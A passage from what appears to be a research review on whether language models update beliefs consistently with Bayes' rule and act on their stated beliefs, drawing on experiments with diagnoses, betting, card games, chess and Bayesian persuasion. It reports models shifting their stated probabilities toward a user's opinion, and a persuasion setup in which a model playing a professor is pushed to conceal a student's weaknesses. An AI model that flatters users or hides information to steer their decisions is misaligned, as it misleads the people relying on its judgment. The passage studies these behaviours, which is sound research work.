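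The mean squared difference between the two posteriors was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the other six models. The highest figure, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, corresponds to a typical difference of about 50 percentage points (the square root of 0.25). Llama was the smallest of the open models and the most consistent of the seven, so larger or more capable models were not always more consistent.

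Pal and colleagues also scored the probabilities against the actual diagnoses. For every model except GPT-4o, the prior had a better Brier score than the posterior, so these models predicted the diagnosis less accurately after seeing more of the record. Posteriors that the researchers computed from these models' priors and likelihoods also scored better than the ones the models gave directly. The models' separate answers evidently contained useful information about the new measurements that the models lost when they did the combining themselves.

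The models often refused to state a probability of diabetes, so the researchers instead asked for a one-letter answer, true or false, and used the probabilities of the two letters as the posteriors. If the extra measurements mainly made the models surer of which letter to write, the Brier score could get worse even as their judgment of the patients improved. The experiment is good evidence that token probabilities do not follow Bayes' rule, but weaker evidence about the beliefs that models state.

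### Updating on evidence and yielding to the user

Stated beliefs can also depend on who is asking. If a user says "I believe the negotiation will succeed", a model that raises its probability of success may be flattering the user, or it may be treating the user's opinion as evidence. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) presents a test to distinguish the two. The models forecast the outcomes of conversations and judged whether actions were moral and whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country. Each model stated its prior, its likelihoods and its posterior in text.

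The researchers obtained the posterior with three prompts. One contained only the evidence, one added that a named third person believed in the outcome, and one added instead that the user did. The third person's opinion is the control. If the user's opinion is equally good evidence, any additional shift it causes is sycophancy. The table gives the shifts in log odds, where a shift of 1 would move a probability of 50% to 73%. For the evidence-only prompt, the last column gives the typical distance (root mean square) between the stated posterior and the one computed from the model's own answers.

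| | Shift for a third person's opinion | Further shift for the user's | Distance from own Bayesian posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.323 | 0.075 | 0.197 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 0.269 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.351 | 0.454 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.079 | 0.624 | 0.293 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.042 | 1.163 | 0.307 |

GPT-4o-mini moved almost as far towards a third person's opinion as towards the user's. The two small Llama models moved a long way towards the user's opinion but hardly responded to a third person's. Without the third-person condition, all of these shifts would have counted as sycophancy.

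Even with no opinion in the prompt, the stated posteriors differed from the models' own Bayesian posteriors by 20 to 45 percentage points. The wording of the question accounts for some of this gap. When Atwell and colleagues instead asked how many times out of ten the model would call the outcome true, GPT-4o-mini's gap rose from 0.197 to 0.420.

Social pressure did not reliably increase these distances. It raised Llama 3.2 1B's by 0.059 but left those of GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 almost unchanged. Atwell and colleagues explain that pressure towards an outcome increased the error where a model had already updated too far towards it, and usually reduced the error where the model had updated too little. This is largely arithmetic, since raising a number that is already too high must increase its error. But it shows that sycophancy can bring a model closer to the Bayesian posterior by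 accident, so closeness to that posterior does not prove independence from the user.

The computed posterior also leaves out the opinion itself, so a model that rationally gave some weight to an informed person's view would move away from that posterior and be counted as less consistent. The comparison between the user and the third person is the stronger part of the study because it does not have this problem.

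### Fitting a correction to reference posteriors

A researcher can learn to correct a model's errors if they are systematic. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* does this for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, using 520 invented market scenarios. Each prompt gave the prior probabilities of a favourable, a weakening and a crisis market, described the three states in words, and listed five pieces of evidence. The model had to answer with one state's code, and the researcher recorded the probability of each code's token.

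In the scenario mentioned earlier, the reference posterior for the favourable state is 0.94, but GPT-4.1-mini gave that state's code a probability of 0.03 and the weakening state's code 0.97. The evidence was mostly favourable, though two of its words, "normal" for funding and "elevated" for volatility, also appeared in the description of a weakening market.

The correction takes logarithms of the ratios between the three probabilities, applies a linear formula, and converts the result back into three probabilities. The formula was fitted to 240 scenarios with known reference posteriors. In the example, the correction raised the probability of the favourable state from 0.03 to 0.81. On 100 scenarios not used in the fitting, it reduced the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the reference posterior from 0.190 to 0.039 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.151 to 0.037 for GPT-4o-mini. Fitting the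 formula for GPT-4.1-mini to only 30 scenarios still reduced the average divergence to 0.045.

The objection about different assumptions applies strongly to the uncorrected figures. The prompt gave the prior but not the likelihoods, so the models had to estimate how often volatility is elevated in a favourable market. They also had to pick a state rather than give a probability. The large initial errors are therefore weak evidence of how well the models apply Bayes' rule. The success of the correction shows that the token probabilities carried much of the information in the evidence, though in a distorted form.

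A deployed system may lack most of what this method needs. The correction holds only for the same model, the same family of prompts and the same kind of evidence, and an update to the model could invalidate it. The method also requires token probabilities for every possible answer and, above all, cases with known reference posteriors. An organisation that can compute those posteriors for every case doesn't need the language model's estimate. The method is useful when exact posteriors are available for a few dozen typical cases but impractical to compute for the rest.

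### Resampling to reduce belief drift

Another repair is meant to make the model consistent with itself, and uses no reference posterior. Under Bayes' rule, a belief should not change in a predictable direction. In the letter game, the employer's posteriors average to her prior of 1/3, so before she looks for a letter she cannot expect her belief to go up or down. Mathematicians call this lack of predictable change the martingale property, and a predictable change is called belief drift.

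Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, looked for drift by having a model answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in the context. Because the model's own answers add no information about the question, the probabilities it gives the options should, on average, stay the same. With Llama-3.1-8B, they drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The researchers could shorten this phase by asking the model the question on its own several times and putting those "seed" answers in the prompt. They also fine-tuned the model so that its early probabilities matched its later ones.

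The table gives the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B on a small version of MMLU, on science exam questions and on questions of common sense.

| | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.246 | 0.125 | 0.107 |
| Resampling without seeds | 0.176 | 0.162 | 0.127 |
| Resampling with five seeds | 0.128 | 0.126 | 0.197 |
| Fine-tuned, with five seeds | 0.157 | 0.085 | 0.067 |

Both seeding and fine-tuning reduced drift, but only the fine-tuned model had a lower ECE on all three sets. Resampling with five seeds nearly doubled the ECE on CommonsenseQA. Without seeds, resampling also cut accuracy on that set from 78% to 50%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that less drift does not guarantee better calibration. A belief can be perfectly stable and still wrong, which also limits the tests that use a model's own prior.

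The method requires a fixed list of possible answers and access to token probabilities. It also requires either many extra answers to each question or permission to fine-tune the model. A business that uses a model through a commercial interface may be able to get only the extra answers, and it has to pay for them.

### Training on Bayesian answers

Fine-tuning can also target the Bayesian posterior directly. Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on the 600 of its own posteriors that were most consistent with its priors and likelihoods. The extra shift towards the user's opinion fell from 1.163 to 0.120. However, the shift towards a third person's opinion rose from about zero to 0.657, so the total shift fell only from 1.161 to 0.776. When the researchers averaged five stated probabilities per question, the total shift rose from 0.505 to 0.774. The training mostly taught the model to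 treat other people's opinions like the user's, and did not make it more independent of them.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) trains one model on the choices of a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly, and another on the correct choices, which the program could not always have known from the evidence. When a model picked the same action as the program, the divergence between their choice probabilities was 0.10 after Bayesian training and 0.26 after training on correct choices. Training on the program's choices, even though some were wrong, thus brought the model's uncertainty closer to the program's. Like the fitted correction, this training needs a task whose Bayesian answer can be computed.

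## Choice experiments and games: do models act on the beliefs they state?

A model may decide badly because its stated belief is wrong or because it acts against that belief. Better calibration can correct a wrong belief, but it does not help if the model does not act on it. A measure of belief-action consistency should count only actions that go against the stated belief.

### Two measures of belief-action consistency

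Both common measures start from the expected payoff of an action under the stated belief. If b(s) is the stated probability of state s, and u(a, s) is the payoff of action a in that state, then

EU(a, b) = Σ b(s) × u(a, s), summed over the states s

The best-response share is the fraction of cases in which the model chooses an action with the highest EU. The payoff lost is the average, over all cases, of

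max EU(a′, b) − EU(a, b)

where a is the chosen action and the maximum covers every available action a′. Neither formula contains the true state or the reference posterior, so a model with absurd beliefs can get a perfect score on both.

The two measures can rank models differently. In the letter game with equal penalties, hiring at a stated belief b has an expected payoff of 2b − 1. Suppose one model states 0.51 for each of 100 students and turns away 20 of them. Its best-response share is 80%, but each error lowers its expected payoff by only 0.02, so it loses an average of 0.004 per student. Another model states 0.95 for each of 100 students and turns away five. Its best-response share is 95%, but each error lowers its expected payoff by 0.90, so it loses an average of 0.045 per student, about eleven times as much.

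The payoff lost therefore better shows how much an inconsistency matters. But calculating it requires exact payoffs, and it doubles if every payoff is doubled. The best-response share requires knowing only the best action, which may explain why it is easier to use in experiments.

### Agreement by chance

A model that acted at random would still choose the best response to its stated belief some of the time. The chance at each decision is the number of best responses divided by the number of available actions. It is 1/2 when the employer can only hire or not hire, and 1/12 in a game with twelve legal moves and one best response.

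Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) calculated this chance level in *Instrumenting Failure* for three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters. The models played five small games with hidden information, including two forms of poker and Liar's Dice, against four kinds of opponent. At each of about 1.2 million decisions, the model chose a move and then, in a separate call, stated a distribution over what the opponent was hiding. The researchers computed the best response to that distribution, assuming both players would follow a near-equilibrium strategy for the rest of the game. The table shows the best-response share in three of the games, with the chance level in brackets.

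| | Kuhn poker | Leduc poker | Liar's Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.63 (0.50) | 0.62 (0.47) | 0.44 (0.14) |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.67 (0.50) | 0.55 (0.48) | 0.18 (0.11) |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.52 (0.50) | 0.58 (0.46) | 0.09 (0.13) |

Qwen's moves matched its stated beliefs least often in Liar's Dice, but that game gives the clearest evidence that its moves followed its beliefs, because random moves would have matched them only 14% of the time. OLMo's moves matched its beliefs 52% of the time in Kuhn poker, which is barely above chance.

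Subtracting the chance level isn't enough if a model always acts the same way. Suppose an employer states the reference posteriors of 5/9 and 0, but hires everyone. Her action is the best response to her stated belief for the 60% of students who have letters, which is 10 points above chance, even though she ignores the letters when she hires. The agreement would still be 60% if we shuffled her decisions among the students, so it is a coincidence.

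In Leduc poker, Mistral similarly made the same move, whatever the cards, whenever it had the same legal moves in the same seat. Its margin of 0.07 over chance in that game is therefore no evidence that it used its beliefs. To correct for this, Kingston and colleagues recalculated the margin using only pairings of game and opponent in which the model ignored the situation in fewer than half of its decisions. The margin was then 0.19 for Qwen over 12 pairings, 0.17 for Mistral over four and −0.04 for OLMo over four.

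Perfect consistency would have given a margin of roughly 0.6, so Qwen and Mistral acted against their stated beliefs much of the time. OLMo's moves were not positively related to its beliefs. The results changed little when the researchers added some randomness to the models' output. But they cover only small models without extended reasoning, and Kingston and colleagues make no claim about language models in general.

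### Bets on the wrong side

A betting experiment can measure which side a model bets on separately from how much it bets. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) gave seven models an imaginary $100 to bet on yes-or-no questions at market odds. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

They began with a fair coin. If the market gives heads a probability of 0.25, a dollar bet on heads returns $4 if the coin lands heads, so it returns $2 on average. A bettor with linear utility, who cares only about the expected amount of money, should therefore bet all $100 on heads. A bettor with logarithmic utility, who values each doubling of her wealth equally, should bet a fraction (b − m)/(1 − m) of her wealth, where b is her probability and m is the market's. Here the fraction is 1/3, or about $33.

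GPT-4o and the two Gemini models placed the optimal bet every time. Of the seven models, only Gemma 2 9B ever chose the wrong side. Most of the models could therefore turn a known probability into a sensible bet.

The models did much worse when they had to supply the probability themselves. The questions came from the forecasting site Metaculus and opened after the models' training data ended. The researchers obtained each model's probability in two ways, from its text and from its token probabilities, and then asked it to bet in line with its beliefs. Under either kind of utility and either measure of belief, every model bet on the side favoured by its own probability at most 79% of the time. Some models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, often did worse than a coin toss, betting against their own probability in most cases.

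Each model chose the same side under linear and logarithmic utility about 90% of the time, so the bets were not simply random. Under logarithmic utility, most models' bets were on average further from the optimal bet than a bet of zero would have been.

One possible defence of the models is that the market's probability is itself evidence, and that they saw it only when they came to bet. A model that first stated 0.70 might reasonably lower its estimate on learning that the market says 0.40. But if it moves only part of the way, say to 0.55, "yes" is still the better side. Learning the market's probability can therefore justify a smaller bet under logarithmic utility, but it justifies switching sides only if the model moves past the market's own figure. (A model that adopted the market's figure exactly would have no reason to prefer either side.)

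A more plausible explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that models bet on the likelier outcome without comparing their probability with the price. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 and the market price is 0.80, it should bet on "no", even though it thinks "yes" is likelier. Under either explanation, the model's bet does not follow from its belief. The score does not depend on whether the forecast was accurate.

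### Choosing whether to act

Many decisions have no stated payoffs, so nobody can say exactly how confident a model must be before it should act. Pal and colleagues instead checked whether the model's behaviour changed with its confidence in the right direction. They asked the model trivia questions and obtained its confidence in each answer. In a separate conversation they asked the same questions, but offered a search tool that would always return the correct answer, for use only if the model was unsure.

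A consistent model should search more often when its confidence is low. The researchers measured this with a rank correlation between confidence and the rate of answering without a search. It is 1 if that rate always rises with confidence and 0 if the two are unrelated, so it needs no correction for chance. The correlations were mostly positive but well below 1. For Mistral Small's stated confidence and Llama's token probabilities, they were close to 0, so these measures of confidence had almost no relation to how often the models searched.

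Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong. A consistent model should give up its less confident answers more readily. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did this best, while the two Gemini models did no better than the much smaller open models. The researchers measured confidence here from token probabilities and repeated sampling, so the experiment doesn't directly test stated beliefs.

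When consistency was measured against sampled confidence, telling the open models to defend confident beliefs and be flexible about uncertain ones raised their consistency score by 0.120. Asking them to add a percentage confidence to their first answer raised it by 0.192. But asking for a brief answer also raised it by 0.097, so part of the improvement may have been unrelated to confidence. When consistency was measured against token probabilities, all three gains were below 0.06.

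In Aggarwal's market study, models' actions changed a lot while their stated beliefs changed little. Aggarwal asked twelve models whether an asset's price would be higher ten trading days later. They could give a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable, and Aggarwal counted any probability as a commitment. The models committed in 6.5% of cases when they saw only the question, in 14.8% when they also saw two past prices, and in 54.0% when they saw a full panel of technical indicators. The average distance of their stated probabilities from 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 percentage points.

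Panels with false numbers had nearly the same effect. In a related experiment with 24 events, models committed in 37.6% of cases with a real panel, 36.8% with one whose numbers were all false, and 24.5% with a much sparser display. The models could read the panels. On questions that could be answered from the data, such as whether an indicator was above a given level, they almost always answered, and were right 99.9% of the time.

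Committing may have been rational, because the prompt attached no payoffs to the three options. A model that answers "52%" may be giving an honest forecast. When Aggarwal counted only answers at least 15 points from 50%, the commitment rate with the full panel was 7.5% instead of 54.0%. The increase in commitment is harder to justify than the rate itself, since a model whose preferences and beliefs stay the same should keep making the same choice. But if models answered only when their probability was at least 5 points from 50%, a small shift in belief could move many cases past that threshold, and averages can hide this.

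Another result supports Aggarwal's view that the models failed to act on a judgment they could make. He told them to classify the question as knowable or not before choosing. With the full panel, they classified it as irreducibly uncertain 90% of the time, and then committed in fewer than 1% of those cases. This triage instruction cut commitment from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an equally long instruction to be thorough and diligent cut it only to 47.6%. The triage instruction both pointed out the relevant consideration and had the models record a verdict before acting, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

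The models also differed in ways that the pooled figures don't show. In the 24-event experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 committed 4.2% of the time with the sparse display and 62.5% of the time with the real panel. Three models committed almost every time with either display, and four never committed, although one of the four mostly gave replies that the researcher's program could not read. These patterns did not carry over to other questions. Claude Opus 4.8 committed on 12.5% of the real panels in this experiment but on 86.1% of the unanswerable questions in a set about cryptocurrency, sports and weather.

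Training can change the behaviour as well. After Aggarwal fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers, the model never committed on the original 40 market questions. But the improvement could disappear when the answer format left the model no room to reason.

### Could any payoffs explain the choices?

Yamin and colleagues test whether any payoffs could reconcile a model's choices with its stated beliefs, so they don't have to assume particular payoffs. They allow for an agent that is only roughly rational, meaning that it tends to choose actions with higher expected payoffs but may act partly at random or lean towards a default. Two conditions must hold if such an agent really has the stated beliefs.

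One is that the action must add no information about the true state once we know the stated belief. The model that states 5/9 for all 54 students with letters but hires only the 30 strong ones fails this condition, because its decisions reveal which students are strong. No payoffs can explain these decisions, since someone who believed 5/9 in every case could not tell the students apart.

Suppose, as a milder violation, that the model hires 20 of the 30 strong students and 8 of the 24 weak ones. The chance that a student is strong is then 71% if the model hired him and 38% if it did not. Predicting whether a student is strong from both the decision and the stated belief gives a mean squared error of 0.220, which is 11% lower than the 0.247 from using the belief alone.

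The other condition is that actions must shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. With two actions, the employer should be at least as likely to hire when the stated probability of "strong" is higher. With three or more, the researchers divide the stated probabilities into five bins and search for any payoffs under which the choices shift in the right direction from each bin to the next. They prove that a roughly rational agent with the stated beliefs could have made these choices if and only if both conditions hold.

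They applied the tests to four language models on four diagnostic tasks, with 200 patients per task and five repetitions. Two tasks used real records of heart disease and diabetes. The other two used probability models that a specialist had built for crying and fever in children. The language models stated the probability of the condition in one conversation and chose in another whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The table shows how much the error in predicting the patient's true condition fell when the action was used along with the stated belief, rather than the belief alone.

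| | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4% | 6.3% | −0.1% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4% | −3.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% | 30.1% | 15.2% |

In a more sensitive test, the action added information in all 16 combinations of model and task. But the amount was usually small for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and Yamin and colleagues conclude that the strongest models come close to acting on their stated beliefs. Heart disease was an exception for DeepSeek-R1, whose actions reduced the error by more than a fifth. The models did better on the direction of their choices, which clearly moved the right way throughout in nine combinations. In six others, the evidence was compatible with no movement between some bins, and only Llama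 on fever clearly failed.

This is a different failure from betting on the wrong side. The models' decisions reflected information about the patient that their stated probabilities left out, so acting strictly on those probabilities might have made the decisions worse. Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not remove the violation, which is unsurprising because recalibration adds no information about the patient.

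The extra information also has less serious explanations. Models tend to state round numbers, so a model might state 0.6 for two patients whom it would distinguish if asked for more decimal places, and then treat them differently. The test also assumes that payoffs depend only on the action and the patient's true condition. A model that simply preferred to be more cautious with older patients could fail it, because age is related to disease. Yamin and colleagues deliberately exclude such preferences, because otherwise any behaviour could count as rational.

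### Acting on a wrong belief

A model can also act on its stated belief and fail because the belief is wrong. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, tested this with a chess variant in which each player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece. Capturing the opponent's royal piece wins the game. On every turn the model chose a move and, in the same reply, named the squares it considered most likely to hold the opponent's royal piece, with a probability for each. A log of the secret transfers showed where the piece had actually been.

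Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had given at least a 50% chance of being royal. If its probabilities had been calibrated, at least half of those pieces should have been royal, but only one was. It was right in 0 of 22 captures in one batch of games and 1 of 40 in another. Other models did better, though on very few captures. GPT-5 mini was right in 2 of 14, Gemini 3 Flash in 7 of 24, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 8.

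These captures mainly reflect inaccurate beliefs. Capturing the royal piece wins the game at once, so it makes sense for the model to take a piece that it says is probably royal. Captures are a biased sample, because pieces that are easy to take are less likely to be the hidden royal piece. But Flash-Lite's beliefs were also poor when Joshi scored every turn from when a transfer became possible. Giving each of the opponent's pieces the same probability would have produced a better Brier score.

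Finding the piece may not have been possible. Even a program built for tracking did not reliably do better against this opponent than assigning equal probabilities. The model's error was therefore to state high confidence when the evidence supported almost none.

Joshi separately examined whether Flash-Lite's captures followed its beliefs. The model had named at least two possible squares in 91 captures, and it captured on one of those squares in 24 of them (26.4%), no more than the 29.2% expected by chance. This doesn't prove inconsistency, because a player may not be able to reach the suspected square and often has other good reasons to capture a piece. To settle this, a researcher would have to compute the value of every legal move under the stated belief, as Kingston and colleagues did for their smaller games.

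In one game, Flash-Lite gave two squares probabilities of 70% and 20% of holding the royal piece, then captured a piece on a third square for ordinary tactical reasons. That piece was the royal one, so the model won. A score based only on wins would count this game as a success, even though the stated belief was wrong and played no part in the winning move.

Both failures can occur in the same model. In the card-game study, the models' stated beliefs differed from the reference posterior for an opponent playing a near-equilibrium strategy by an average total variation distance of 0.250 to 0.288. A player who never updated its initial belief would have been closer. Even the best response to such beliefs would often have been a poor move. When the models in Aggarwal's study committed to a price forecast, the AUROC of their probabilities was 0.346, which is worse than chance. Someone who bet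 on the direction the models rated more likely would have lost more often than won, so acting more consistently on those probabilities would not have helped.

### Does good calibration predict consistency?

Pal and colleagues compared the models' calibration on each task with their consistency in the three experiments. The rank correlations ranged from −0.46 to 0.69 and averaged 0.17. Accuracy on the task was a somewhat better predictor of consistency, with an average correlation of 0.51. They conclude that consistency is a largely separate property that calibration tests do not detect.

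The data are too limited to establish that calibration and consistency are unrelated. With seven models, a single rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level, and none of the correlations with calibration did, so a moderate relationship could easily have gone undetected. The results do show that a low ECE does not guarantee consistency.

A comparison between ways of measuring confidence is harder to interpret because the averages cover different experiments. Confidence from repeated sampling had the lowest average ECE (0.117) and the highest average consistency (0.614), but it was measured only in the user challenges, and only for the three open models. Stated confidence, measured only in the betting and search experiments, had a much lower average ECE than token probabilities (0.127 against 0.428) but also a lower average consistency (0.361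 against 0.472). The ranking may therefore reflect the tasks as much as the methods.

The medical study also tested coherence, meaning whether a model's probabilities fit together. Yamin and colleagues asked for the probability of disease before and after revealing a further fact about the patient, and checked whether the later probabilities averaged to the earlier one. Similarly, models that did well on the tests of action did not necessarily do well on this one.

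### Risk aversion, assumed payoffs and separate calls

Risk aversion can look like inconsistency. Suppose an employer faces equal stated penalties but feels a loss 1.5 times as strongly as a gain. At a belief of 5/9, hiring is worth 5/9 − 1.5 × 4/9, or −1/9, so she declines. A researcher who assumed that she valued gains and losses equally would count this as an error, although she used her belief correctly. The same problem affects the card games, where researchers calculate the best response by assuming that the model wants to maximize its expected winnings.

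Some of the findings hold despite this objection. A risk-averse bettor may bet less than the optimal amount or nothing, but she has no reason to bet on a side that is unfavourable by her own probability. A cautious model may search more often than a bold one, but it should still search more when its confidence is lower. Yamin and colleagues prove that risk aversion alone cannot produce the extra information in the models' diagnoses, because a risk-averse agent with the same belief about two patients would still diagnose both the same way, apart from random variation.

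Models may also have aims other than the payoffs in the prompt. For example, developers train them to be helpful, which could make a model answer a market question even when it expects to learn or gain nothing. A model told to assume linear utility may also not act as if it had that utility. But most of the same models followed this instruction almost perfectly in the coin experiment, where they knew the probability, so failure to follow it is a weaker explanation for the bets.

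Asking for the belief and the action in separate calls creates a more general difficulty. It prevents the stated belief from influencing the action, but the model may not have the same belief in both calls. Suppose that two requests for the same belief fall on the same side of the hiring threshold only 80% of the time. A model that formed a new belief in each call, and always acted on it, would match its separately stated belief only 80% of the time. Researchers could therefore ask for the belief twice and use the rate of agreement as a realistic maximum for consistency. The variation can be large. Joshi cites a study of the party game Mafia in which asking again about an unchanged situation produced a different answer 34.8% of the time.

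The prompts for the two calls may also differ in more than the question. In the card-game study, the belief prompt included an instruction to assume an opponent that could not be exploited, while the action prompt did not describe the opponent, so a model could reasonably have imagined different opponents in the two calls. Kingston and colleagues consider this the main alternative explanation for the low agreement they found between beliefs and actions, and they plan to repeat the study with matching prompts.

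Joshi asked for the belief and the move in one reply, which removes the difference in context. But the model may then adjust its belief to fit a move it has already chosen, or its move to fit the belief. Agreement within one reply is therefore weaker evidence that the belief would guide the model when it isn't asked to state it.

Another possible explanation is that models act on an internal estimate that none of these methods captures. Pal and colleagues accept this as part of the explanation, because stated confidence, token probabilities and sampling gave different consistency scores and so cannot all measure the same belief perfectly. They think it equally possible that models have no fixed belief that governs every decision. In either case, the mismatch is a problem for anyone who uses the stated probability to predict what a model will do.

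## Simulated persuasion games: announcing the sender's rule to the receiver

In the card games, some of the mismatch between beliefs and actions may have arisen because the model's stated beliefs and its moves reflected different assumptions about the opponent. In a persuasion game, a researcher can remove the uncertainty about the other player by telling the receiving model how the sender chooses its messages. The researcher can then check whether the model's stated posterior becomes more accurate and whether its action follows from that posterior.

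### Bayesian persuasion and the obedience constraint

Bayesian persuasion is a model of communication in which the sender can influence the receiver's action only by controlling what she learns. As in the letter game, he commits to a signalling rule before he learns the state, and she knows the rule when she updates her belief and acts. He therefore chooses the rule that maximizes his expected payoff, given how she will respond.

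A message affects payoffs only through the action it leads to, so the sender never needs more messages than the receiver has actions. We can therefore treat each message as a recommendation, such as "hire" or "don't hire". The receiver follows a recommendation only if she cannot do better by ignoring it, which is the obedience constraint. If the rule π recommends action a with probability π(a | s) in state s, and u is the receiver's payoff, the constraint is

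Σ P(s) × π(a | s) × [u(a, s) − u(a′, s)] ≥ 0, summed over the states s

for every recommended action a and every alternative a′. In the letter game, where the professor recommends weak students at rate q, the constraint for "hire" is

1/3 × 1 × 1 + 2/3 × q × (−1) = (1 − 2q)/3 ≥ 0

The left side is also the employer's expected payoff per student, and it falls to zero at the professor's best rate of 1/2. The constraint for "don't hire" always holds, because only weak students go without a letter.

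Li and colleagues work through a courtroom example with the same structure. A prosecutor wants convictions, and a judge gains 1 for each correct verdict. 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor presents every guilty defendant as guilty, and can also present up to 3/7 of the innocent ones as guilty before the judge stops convicting on the prosecutor's word. At that rate the judge convicts 60% of defendants, half of them innocent. Her verdicts are correct 70% of the time, the same as if she had acquitted everyone.

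In both examples the sender's best rule gives the receiver no benefit, even though her beliefs are correct. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) shows that acting on the forecasts of a perfectly calibrated predictor is equivalent to acting on the posterior means of a corresponding signalling rule. The professor could therefore send numbers instead of letters. At his best rate he would state a probability of 1/2 for two students in three and 0 for the rest. These forecasts have an ECE of 0, but the professor has deliberately made them too vague to benefit the employer.

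### Cheap talk

If the sender does not commit to a rule, the game is one of cheap talk. The receiver still updates her belief and chooses her best action, but *Information Bargaining* (2025) explains that she does not know the signalling rule in advance. A theorist uses the rule only to work out the equilibrium, in which each side's behaviour is a best response to the other's. In the letter game, the employer then ignores the letters, so the professor places nobody and would do better if he could commit. The employer earns 0 without commitment, and also earns 0 if the professor commits to the rate that is best for him.

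Kamenica and Lin find that if preferences are random and the receiver has two actions, the sender gains nothing from commitment in at least a quarter of cases. This share approaches a quarter as the number of states grows. They also find that a school benefits from committing to a grading policy only if it prefers to grade unfairly. The professor's best rule is unfair in this way, since he recommends one weak student and not another who is just as weak.

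### What an announced rule could change

Suppose an employer does not know the professor's rule and trusts every letter. She states a probability of 1.0 that a student with a letter is strong, and 0 for the others. At a rate of 0.4, 60% of students have a letter and 5/9 of those are strong, so her ECE is 0.6 × (1 − 5/9), or 0.267. An employer who knows the rule can state 5/9 for students with a letter, which gives an ECE of 0.

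The trusting employer's ECE is always 2q/3, the share of all students who are weak and have a letter. The table compares her with an informed employer at several values of q. Both employers hire whenever their stated posterior is at least 1/2.

| Rate for weak students | Reference posterior after a letter | ECE, trusting | Payoff, trusting | Payoff, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.133 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
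| 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.267 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.533 | −0.200 | 0 |

Announcing the rule improves calibration at every rate, but it improves the employer's decisions only when the rate is above 1/2. It doesn't change her belief-action consistency. The trusting employer's only mistake is in her beliefs, and she already hires students she believes are strong, so her actions are best responses to her stated beliefs even without the announcement.

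Announcing the rule might still improve consistency for a model that guesses the missing rate differently each time. Suppose the model assumes a rate of 0.3 when a researcher asks for its belief, and 0.7 when she asks in a separate conversation whether to hire the student. It states a posterior of 0.63 but rejects the student, because a rate of 0.7 implies a posterior of only 0.42. Putting the true rate in both prompts would remove this mismatch and raise the measured consistency, even though the model had used Bayes' rule and chosen the best response all along.

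An announcement could also reduce consistency, if the model revises its stated belief but keeps following recommendations. If it is told that the rate is 0.8, it might state 0.38 for a student with a letter and hire him anyway. Its calibration would then be perfect, but its actions would match its beliefs only for the 13% of students without a letter. Experiments are needed to determine which of these effects dominates.

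Such experiments should avoid the professor's best rate, which is 1/2. At that rate, an employer who states the correct posterior of 1/2 expects to earn nothing whether she hires or not. Both actions are best responses, so her best-response share is 100% and her payoff lost is 0 whatever she does. A model that hired at random, regardless of its stated belief, would get the same perfect scores. The test is also uninformative when the stated posterior is slightly wrong. If the model states 0.49 and hires, it has formally acted against its belief, but the expected loss is only 0.02, and it might have stated 0.50 if asked again.

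The problem is common in Bayesian persuasion because a sender who wants more hires or convictions raises his rate until the obedience constraint binds. Experiments that let the sender optimize its rule therefore tend to produce cases where the receiver's actions are least informative about its belief. A better test would use fixed rates below and above 1/2, such as 0.2 and 0.8, so that a model acting on its belief should hire at one rate and not at the other.

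### How Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion works

Li and colleagues run these games in ordinary language. In their version of the letter game, one instance of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, generates a student's background, including grades, projects and internships. A second instance, acting as the professor, reads this background and writes a letter. A third, acting as the employer, reads the letter and decides whether to hire the student.

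The professor's signalling rule is a short instruction about writing style, consisting of a category and a value, such as "tone" and "positive". Changing this instruction changes the letters without retraining the model, so finding a good strategy means searching over prompts. The search begins with one instruction for each player. A program has the models play the game under every pairing of instructions, records the average payoffs, and uses them to calculate how often each player should use each instruction. A language model then proposes new instructions that might do better against the other player's current mixture. The program adds these and repeats the process until neither side finds an improvement. At each step, the proposing model receives the ten best categories found so far and suggests eight new ones.

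The researchers made two additions to help the professor find a persuasive strategy. First, they converted the obedience constraint into a penalty on his payoff. Computing the penalty exactly would require a sum over all possible students and actions, so they estimated it from the current student and a prediction of what the employer would do. Second, they had another model assess how well each letter concealed information and gave the professor three rounds to revise it. They did this because the model playing the professor, which its developer had trained to be honest and helpful, tended not to hide a student's weaknesses.

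The verbalized commitment assumption is extra text in the employer's prompt. The prompt includes the professor's writing style, the probability that he uses it, the prior of about 1/3, and a warning that professors may conceal or invent information.

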